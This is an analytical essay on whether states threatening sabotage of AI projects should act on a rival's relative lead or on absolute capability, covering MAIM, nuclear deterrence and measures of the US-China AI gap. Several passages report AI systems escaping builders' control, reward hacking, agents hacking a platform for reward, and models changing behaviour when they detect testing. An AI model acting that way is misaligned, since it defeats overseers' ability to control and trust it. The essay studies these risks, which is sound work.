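# Relative lead or absolute capability: choosing the threshold for preventive action against AI projects

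## The two thresholds and when they disagree

Preventive action is an attack, sabotage or other coercion meant to stop a danger that a state expects but that is not yet imminent. Governments have considered it against rivals' nuclear programmes since the 1940s and have sometimes carried it out. Some strategists now think states will do the same to AI projects, by cyber, physical or economic means, and that the threat of such action could hold back dangerous projects. A state making this threat needs a threshold for acting on it. The threshold can be relative, so that the state acts when a rival's AI pulls too far ahead, or absolute, so that it acts when anyone's AI becomes too capable, regardless of who is ahead.

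The question arose from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states can deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They feared that a rival would either lose control of such a system or keep control and dominate everyone else. They did not specify exactly what should trigger sabotage, and much of the later criticism concerned that trigger.

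The question has since become less hypothetical, because the United States and China now have somewhere to discuss it. In late September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed at the same summit to set up a safety channel. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That pledge does not settle how far ahead a project may get, or how capable it may become.

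### Preventive and pre-emptive action

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates prevention from pre-emption by how close the danger is. A state pre-empts when it believes that an adversary is about to attack and that striking first would be better than being struck first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state acts preventively when it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. RAND treats pre-emption and prevention as two ends of a continuum, along which the same two factors matter: how certain the state is that the adversary will attack if left alone, and how much better off the state would be if it struck first. The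 law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually rejects prevention.

Action against an AI project is preventive under the older distinction between prevention and pre-emption, because the deterrer (the state making the threat) fears what its rival might do after the project succeeds rather than an imminent attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call such action pre-emption and argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Governments may come to accept that argument.

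Karl Mueller, the lead author of the RAND study, broadens the definition for AI in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He counts cyberattacks and similar means as well as armed force, so sabotage well short of war qualifies, whether the aim is to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict or to remove a threat altogether. Mueller also points out that a country that already has the most advanced AI might strike to keep its advantage, so the deterrer can be the leader, the follower (the state next behind it) or some third country.

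### Denial, punishment and the need for a trigger

Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an action less likely to succeed, or by punishment, which leaves the actor worse off even if it succeeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, gives the examples of arming an ally against invasion (denial) and imposing economic sanctions on the invader (punishment). The MAIM threat is mainly one of denial, since the AI project would be disabled before it achieved its aim. It becomes punishment at higher levels of escalation, where the deterrer threatens things unrelated to AI. MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state, and so expects the deterrer to drift towards punishment, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

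Both kinds of threat are conditional. If a state is going to attack whatever its rival does, the rival gains nothing by holding back, so the threat works only with an implied promise to leave the rival alone if it doesn't cross some line. Of the seven conditions MIRI sets for successful deterrence, three concern that line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The other four concern the deterrer's capability and will, the size of the penalty, and whether the rival responds to penalties at all. For Taiwan, the American line is the start of a Chinese attack, which would be obvious to everyone.

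In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can develop AI in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). No one has published what a jet must do to get shot down, but Russia is still more careful than it would otherwise be.

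These examples show that a threat can deter while its threshold stays vague, though an unattacked power grid may have other explanations. They do not show that a state can avoid choosing between lead and level. A Russian pilot knows that flying further in is more dangerous, and a hacker knows that doing more damage is too. But suppose a country leading in AI gives its best model to the follower. The gap closes, while the leading system is as capable as before and a second country now has it. Unless the leader knows whether the deterrer cares about lead or level, it cannot tell whether the gift has made an attack less likely. A deterrer can be vague about where the line falls on a scale, but its rival must know which scale it is using to know what restraint would involve.

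### The two rules

A relative-lead threshold triggers a response when one state's AI is ahead of its rivals' by more than a stated gap. For example, a government might announce that it will disable any project that puts a rival more than twelve months ahead of it. The rationale is that a state's power depends on how its capabilities compare with its rivals'. Delaney observes that "the gap in capabilities is what counts", and that there is no single point called superintelligence at which arriving a week early brings supremacy. A follower that stays nearly as good is unlikely to lose its independence. The danger to it is a rival's decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. The opposite condition is near-peer parity, in which the gap is too small for either side to dominate the other.

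The gap here means months of progress at the ordinary pace, which can differ a good deal from calendar months. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design the next generation of AIs without human researchers, and suppose that it speeds up progress tenfold. At that rate, a lead of three calendar months would equal thirty months of ordinary progress, so a state that looked only a little ahead would already be far past the twelve-month threshold.

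An absolute-capability threshold triggers a response when any project reaches a stated level of capability, whatever level others have reached. A government might announce that it will disable any project that begins an intelligence recursion, whether that project is ahead, level with another or well behind. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line. A stricter rule of the same type predates MAIM. MIRI recalls that in 2023 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. A country that broke the moratorium could be attacked even if its AI were less capable than every other country's.

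MIRI objects that recursive self-improvement comes too late to be the threshold, because it leaves so little room to stop a breakout (a rapid advance, open or secret, from a permitted position to a decisive or dangerous one).

The two rules also suit different deterrers. Only followers and third countries can use a relative-lead threshold, because a leader's rivals are behind it and so never cross the threshold. Any state can announce an absolute threshold, but it then has to explain what it will do when its own laboratories reach that threshold.

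### Four cases

The table applies both illustrative rules, a twelve-month lead and an intelligence recursion, to every combination of gap and level. "Low" means only that no project has begun a recursion, so the systems could still be very powerful.

| Gap between leader and follower | Highest capability reached | Relative-lead rule | Absolute-capability rule | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
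| Small | Low | Does not fire | Does not fire | Yes |
| Large | High | Fires | Fires | Yes |
| Large | Low | Fires | Does not fire | No |
| Small | High | Does not fire | Fires | No |

Neither rule gives a reason to attack when the gap between projects is small and the level of capability is low, and both do when the gap is large and the level is high. Most of the argument over MAIM has been about the second situation. Delaney, for example, reconstructs the proposal from the premise that the United States develops superintelligence while no other country has anything similar. Hendrycks and Khoja describe recursion as a route both to dominance and to loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside its builders' control with catastrophic results. When one state is advancing far ahead of the others, an author can cite both dangers without choosing between them.

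The choice of threshold therefore matters only in the two rows where the answers differ. Even a contest that ends with both rules triggered will almost always pass through one of those rows first, because the gap and the level will rarely cross their thresholds on the same day. The relative rule triggers first if the leader pulls away early and starts a recursion later. If two states start recursions together and one then pulls ahead, the absolute rule triggers first.

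**A large gap at a low level of capability.** Suppose one country's AI is eighteen months ahead but humans still direct the research everywhere. The leader's project would be disabled under the relative rule but left alone under the absolute rule. The case for acting is that a lead may be dangerous long before superintelligence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, projects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with such an advantage might build enough weapons quickly enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that even a smaller gap, of several months, could confer a massive advantage and lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

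James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks fears of this kind are overdone. A nuclear power can respond with decoys, random movement and isolated command systems, and an attacker can never rehearse the actual strike, so even an enormous economic and conventional lead would not make invasion safe. If he is right, the relative rule would start a confrontation between nuclear powers over a lead that the follower could have tolerated, whereas the absolute rule would fail to trigger action as the follower lost its deterrent if the FAI forecast is right. Fearon has the stronger argument on whether a disarming strike would work, since cheap hardware alone is not enough to find submarines. That may not keep the peace, however, because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, as Mueller argues in the same volume, and a frightened government may not wait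 for the technical question to be settled. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) therefore looks for ways the leading state could reassure its adversaries that it will not trample them, which might keep them from starting a preventive war even while the gap remains.

**Parity at a high level.** Suppose two countries are running recursions with almost equally capable systems. Neither can dominate the other, so the relative rule does not call for action, but the absolute rule calls for disabling both. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely in a full-throttle recursion. Parity does not protect against this and may add to the risk, because either project could go wrong. If each had an independent 10% chance of escaping control (an illustrative figure, much lower than theirs), the chance that at least one escaped would be 19%. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to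 Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, which makes it nearly irrelevant who is ahead.

A commenter defending MAIM beneath the article by Wildeford and Delaney insists that the gap between nations, not the absolute capability of any one of them, decides whether a state is in grave peril. But the same commenter gives a high perceived risk of losing control as a separate reason to sabotage a project, so even this defense of the relative view includes a second trigger that does not depend on the gap.

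Someone who thinks the systems can be controlled will see little point in attacking two evenly matched projects and risking a war. Also, the most likely enforcer of the rule is one of the two countries. If it disabled its rival's recursion and continued its own, it would be using an absolute rule to win a relative lead. Delaney expects that China would provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, and that the United States would be more willing to settle if China accepted limits on its own development too.

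## Decide which danger the threat is meant to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a rival will either lose control of its AI or keep control and dominate other states. They expect those states to disable the project before anyone finds out which will happen, because either outcome threatens their survival.

The rest of the MAIM argument builds on this. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting such a project against a capable state would take so much time and effort that its owner would become much less competitive. A state that bids for dominance must therefore expect its rivals to stop it, and has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this can produce a stalemate without long treaty negotiations, as long as governments recognise their situation. They hope the stalemate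 will postpone superintelligence while states find ways to check on one another's projects, but they do not want the stalemate to last for decades.

This argument reaches the same conclusion whether or not the rival keeps control, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely each outcome is. That is enough to predict that governments will be alarmed. A government choosing a threshold needs to know more, because the two dangers depend on different things.

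### What each danger depends on

The danger of domination depends mainly on the gap between the leading state and its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of domination. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries with AI-enabled cyberweapons or drones, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome those deterrents as well. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, where the difference between the two sides was what mattered. The level of capability matters too, since a two-year lead in photo-sorting software would threaten nobody. But once AI is powerful enough to decide wars, the danger to a trailing state depends on how far behind it is.

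The risk of losing control of an AI does not depend in the same way on one project's lead over another. An AI that escapes its builders threatens them along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think one person could cause this by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. It could also happen during an intelligence recursion, and they imagine one in which 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Engineers could not rehearse its later stages at full scale without risking disaster, so they might get only one chance to keep it under control. The risk depends on the quality of a project's safeguards as well as its level of capability, so a threshold based on capability alone will treat careful and careless projects alike.

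Hendrycks and colleagues switch between the two dangers without saying so. Just after presenting them, they write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which concerns the gap between rivals. Later in the same chapter, they write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project "poses an unacceptable risk", and a project could pose such a risk while level with its rivals or behind them. A leader that stayed far ahead but never began a recursion might be safe from attack under the second standard but not under the first.

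In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja explain why a recursion could lead to both dangers. A state whose AIs do research at machine speed could leap so far ahead that a rival only months behind would never catch up. The state might also lose control of its AIs' successors, because the AIs would have broad freedom to design them with little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the state's allies would be gravely concerned. Allies have little reason to fear subjugation, so if Britain objected to an American recursion, it would presumably be worried about loss of control, and it would object much less to a long American lead with humans still directing the research.

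Recursion is therefore a good trigger for preventive action against both dangers only if one state starts it alone and could not already dominate others through human-directed research.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to act because a rival's sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers would be unlike the many military disadvantages that states tolerate. They argue that the rival could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Acting would also require little change, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it when much less is at stake.

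That last point supports spying and preparation better than it supports an attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is currently seen as normal, legitimate business, while missile strikes on data centres are seen as unacceptable. A government would have to be very confident that superintelligence meant domination before it launched one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. But they still think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AIs were evidently improving themselves at an explosive rate.

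### How the two dangers combine

A small calculation shows how much depends on each danger. All the figures are illustrations. Let r be the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, and let d be the chance that, if it keeps control, its lead means subjugation for the deterrer. The chance of one disaster or the other is then

h = r + (1 − r)d

The factor (1 − r) is there because the rival can dominate others only if it has kept control. Let V be the loss the deterrer would suffer in either disaster, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and K the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of war. The attack pays when

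s × h × V > K

Suppose V is 100, s is 0.5 and K is 20. That value of K would fit an attack with a one-in-five chance of starting a war as bad as the disaster itself. The attack is then worthwhile only if h is greater than 0.4. The table gives the value of d needed for h to reach 0.4 at several values of r.

| Chance that the rival loses control (r) | Attack pays if the chance of subjugation (d) is above |
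|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

At parity neither side can dominate the other, so d is zero and an attack is justified only if r exceeds 0.4. If r is only 0.1, the chance of subjugation must exceed one in three. The original MAIM argument amounts to setting d at 1. That makes h equal to 1 whatever the value of r, so Hendrycks and colleagues can make their case without estimating the chance of losing control. If d is any lower, h depends on that estimate.

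The formula also shows that a government can wait too long if it considers only one danger. Suppose r and d are both 0.25. A government that considered only subjugation would wait until d passed 0.4, and one that considered only loss of control would wait until r passed 0.4. Neither would act, although h is already about 0.44, high enough for an attack to be in its interest.

The answer depends on the type of attack. If covert interference had an expected cost of 1 and the same chance of success, it would be justified once h exceeded 0.02. If the expected cost were 50, no attack could be justified, because h would have to exceed 1. A threshold therefore makes sense only for a particular response. A risk can also be too high to accept without being high enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable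 chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and they want governments to hold AI to a similar standard. A rival running a 10% risk of losing control would exceed Compton's limit by a factor of more than 30,000, but on the figures above, this risk alone would not justify an attack with an expected cost of 20.

Using one V for both disasters simplifies by treating them as equally bad. Delaney makes the same assumption when he writes that a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence (one pursuing goals its builders did not intend) would be no better for China than American dominance. Some governments might think one is worse than the other. If the deterrer thought subjugation half as bad as loss of control, and r were 0.1, d would have to exceed two-thirds instead of one-third.

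The formula also holds only if the deterrer isn't running the same risk at home. Suppose two states have equally advanced projects, and each has the same independent chance r of losing control. If one disables the other's project and continues its own, the chance that at least one loses control falls from 1 − (1 − r)² to r, a reduction of r(1 − r), which is at most 0.25. With s at 0.5 and V at 100, the attacker gains at most 12.5, less than the 20 it loses by attacking. On these figures, fear of losing control cannot justify attacking an equal unless the attacker also stops its own project.

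### How likely states are to act

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and gives his credence in each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the deterrer, but notes that the roles could change.

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar (about 70%). Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or that China is no longer a great power.
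2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down instead of risking a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that such threats and attacks slow AI development by six months or more. Multiplying them is valid because he estimates each one assuming the earlier premises are true.

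This estimate is for a response to a gap in capabilities. Its first premise is that no other country has similar capabilities, in keeping with Delaney's remark that the gap is what counts. Yet one reason he gives for that premise is that a misaligned superintelligence may take over, which would be just as frightening if China had an equally good system. Estimating the chance that China would act out of fear of losing control, even if its AI were equally capable, requires a different first premise, for example that China will expect a catastrophe if anyone begins a recursion. With an illustrative credence of 30% in that premise and the other two unchanged, the result would be about 11%. The third premise might then deserve a higher credence, since the United States would be in the same danger. Delaney suggests that the United States could avoid appearing to submit by attributing its slowdown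 to its own safety worries.

The first premise is also about what China expects, which may differ from what would happen. Delaney thinks Chinese intelligence will follow American AI closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A deterrer with that view might miss a real danger, while one that expected too much of AI might attack over a lead that would never have let the United States dominate it.

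### Whether a lead can overcome nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. AI may keep advancing without a sudden jump, as they think it did from 2022 to 2025, when China stayed only about six months behind the United States. China could also steal the leading models. If they are right about either, large gaps will be rare or short-lived, and a relative-lead threshold will seldom trigger preventive action. They also suggest that the follower's nuclear forces might survive whatever the leader's AI does. This is a bigger problem for a relative threshold, because a large gap could then open without endangering the follower, and the threshold would still call for an unnecessary attack.

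Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first point by arguing that today's short gap doesn't show what will happen after a recursion begins. Delaney himself notes that China has less computing power, so it might be unable to compete even if it stole the same models. These are good reasons to think a large gap could open, but they don't address the nuclear question.

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that any attacker could rely on a disarming strike. He uses North Korea to show how little a rival's size matters. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In Fearon's account, a serious conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome,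 and a follower in AI would care a great deal about its own survival.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. They argue that an attacker would need to find every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, and that one surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. A president would also have to trust that an AI system had found them all. They add that the United States did not act on its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

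*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a commentary in the online outlet AI Frontiers, offers a direct reply. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that retaliation has been secure because overcoming it costs too much, and that AI could change the costs. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If a lead in AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse, because the leader could counter each missile the follower added for a tenth of the missile's price.

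On Pimpale's argument, North Korea is an imperfect guide because its rivals, though much richer, cannot neutralise its weapons more cheaply than it can make them. Even cheap interceptors would not give the leader certainty, and Fearon notes that a follower could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

But the follower may be in danger well before the leader could count on escaping retaliation. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing disagreement among nuclear strategists. Many academics see little use in destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating, while the US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader that shares the government's view may threaten more and concede less as its AI improves, even if it never expects to disarm its rival completely.

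Speed could matter more than the size of the lead. Winter-Levy expects periods of vulnerability for the follower if AI turns into military advantage faster than the follower adapts its forces. He thinks some of these periods might be hard to predict, because a state could improve its analysis of the intelligence it already collects without building anything visible. He and Lalwani concede that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects AI's effect on nuclear stability to depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A twelve-month lead that is harmless to a state that can disperse its forces quickly could therefore be dangerous to a state that disperses them slowly.

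The deterrer also has to decide what it counts as subjugation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It could still win proxy wars, because nuclear powers rarely make nuclear threats over other people's territory. They write that if the United States lost the race, it would no longer be able to police the globe but could still defend itself. If Washington counted only threats to its own territory, it might put d at 0.1. If it also counted the loss of its position in Asia, it might choose 0.5. With r at 0.1, h would be 0.19 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so on the figures used earlier, whether to attack would depend entirely on the definition.

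Goldstein and Salib expect grave danger if deterrence did fail, no matter who was winning. States afraid of losing their arsenals might allow junior commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or might set up systems to launch them automatically. Waiting would then be so dangerous that a relative-lead threshold would look more attractive, but K would also be higher for anyone who attacked.

Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, since it cannot otherwise compete. Russia could fear domination even if the United States and China were level, so parity between them does not reduce d to zero for every country.

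### How likely loss of control is

Arguments about nuclear deterrence affect only d. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could become a threat in their own right. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument against panicking over a rival's lead and still want an absolute-capability threshold.

Fearon comes close to giving a reason for one. If we let ourselves imagine that AI could do anything physics allows, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He means this as a criticism of limitless speculation. Rendall and colleagues object that he is too quick to set superintelligence aside because we cannot define it well. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine,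 yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their objection is a fair reason not to set r at zero, but it doesn't help in choosing a higher number.

Developers train AI systems with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AIs will knowingly break rules to earn reward. They also note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring. These findings are a reason to think it more likely that a project would go wrong without its builders noticing, but we can't tell from them how often such a failure would become irreversible.

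Expert opinion is also hard to translate into a value for r. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but such an AI might still fail to get power, or its builders might catch it in time. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

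Some optimists suggest that a superintelligence would work out what is right and act on it. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and that an AI that reached them might not care. A better reason to doubt that threats are needed to prevent loss of control is that the builders would be among the first victims, so they should want to avoid it anyway. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Self-interest would then not be enough, and outside pressure might be useful.

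The risk depends heavily on the type of recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control highly likely in a full-throttle recursion with the best safeguards available in 2025. If they are right, r is probably above 0.4, and on the earlier figures an attack could be reasonable even at parity, provided the attacker also stopped. A slower recursion, in which people checked each generation before allowing the next, might be much less risky. If so, a rule against all recursions would sometimes require an attack that the danger did not justify. Hendrycks and Khoja think threats can be useful without stopping AI altogether, because threatening to sabotage the riskiest methods would encourage a rival to choose safer ones.

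The deterrer should also compare an attack with its other options, which depend on the danger. A follower that fears domination can strengthen its own nuclear forces, as Fearon recommends, although this would be harder if Pimpale is right about costs. Extra submarines would not help against an AI that nobody controls. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research by the United States and China, because it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. A government that mainly feared loss of control would want its rival to have that knowledge even if the rival was ahead.

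## Write and measure a relative-lead threshold

A government that threatens to act if a rival gets too far ahead in AI has to decide how to measure the lead. It could compare the two countries' best models on tests, their computing power, the speed of their AI research, or how much their armed forces use AI. The choice of measure can change the size of the lead and even which country appears to be ahead.

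In July 2026, assessments differed on whether a Chinese model had caught up with the best American ones. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a week after the release, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published much weaker results for cyberattacks in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a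 company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5.

A deterrer would have thought the American lead was gone if it looked at coding, but large if it looked at cyberattacks. A country afraid of domination has more reason to care about cyberattacks.

### Months behind on tests

CAISI's estimates of the gap use a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model completes the task is

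p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' actual results, and then compares the best Chinese models with earlier American ones. CAISI (2026) did this in May with 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI therefore put China about eight months behind.

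The statistical error in this estimate is small. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of completing a task by ten, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each give or take 28. The difference is 460 points, give or take about 40. The choice of tests and models affects the estimate much more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks.

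The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has been as small as four months and as large as fourteen. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. A twelve-month threshold would therefore be above most current estimates but within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

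Newspapers usually give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The research programme SPAR got anything from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method (*Close, But How Close?*, 2026).

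The percentage-point gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 completes an easy task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it 99% of the time, a gap of nine points. If DeepSeek V4 completes a hard task 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it 78% of the time, a gap of 58 points. The actual results follow the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 78% and 44% on CAISI's own private software test. Changing the test could therefore move a model across a percentage-point threshold in either direction.

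### Computing power and military use

The American lead looks far bigger when measured in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at about seven to one. Parrack considers computing power the real American advantage, because a rival could erase a lead of a few months by stealing models or copying their behaviour.

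The newest comparison of individual sites is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI. It estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could rem, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips Huawei had installed there, allowing four months between sale and use. The result was about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the usual unit of comparison.

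The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Colossus 2 could therefore have from 8 to more than 30 times Horinger's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

Comparing two sites doesn't show the ratio between two countries, and national comparisons vary even more. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and 24 in China, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But their count includes data centres of all kinds, and Huawei's chips do less computation per gigawatt than Nvidia's. They also note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. At the other extreme, Somala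 and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, though Nvidia also sells outside the United States and China has other suppliers.

Measuring compute in H100 equivalents is also imperfect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's. But how much of that speed a project can use depends on its software, and Somala and Bye say Huawei is still improving its software.

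Computing power is better as a warning of a future lead than as a measure of the present one. If the threshold were a five-to-one advantage in computing power, the United States would already have crossed it, even though its best models were only six to nine months ahead.

Military use is harder to measure from outside. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's top models several months or more behind, but said Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about applying AI across the economy. He also said China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. A country with slightly worse models could field them sooner and more widely, and so be ahead in military use, which matters most to a neighbour that fears attack. Tests of cyber ability are the closest public measure of military use, but they show what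 a model can do, and an army may be slow to adopt it.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

CAISI's eight-month figure covers only released models, but companies also have private ones. Parrack mentions, for example, that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. Suppose the leader's best private model is five months ahead of its best public one, while the follower's is only one month ahead. The real gap is then twelve months, and the leader has reached the threshold without any public sign of it. Each side knows its own private models but has to guess at the other's, so the two may honestly calculate different gaps.

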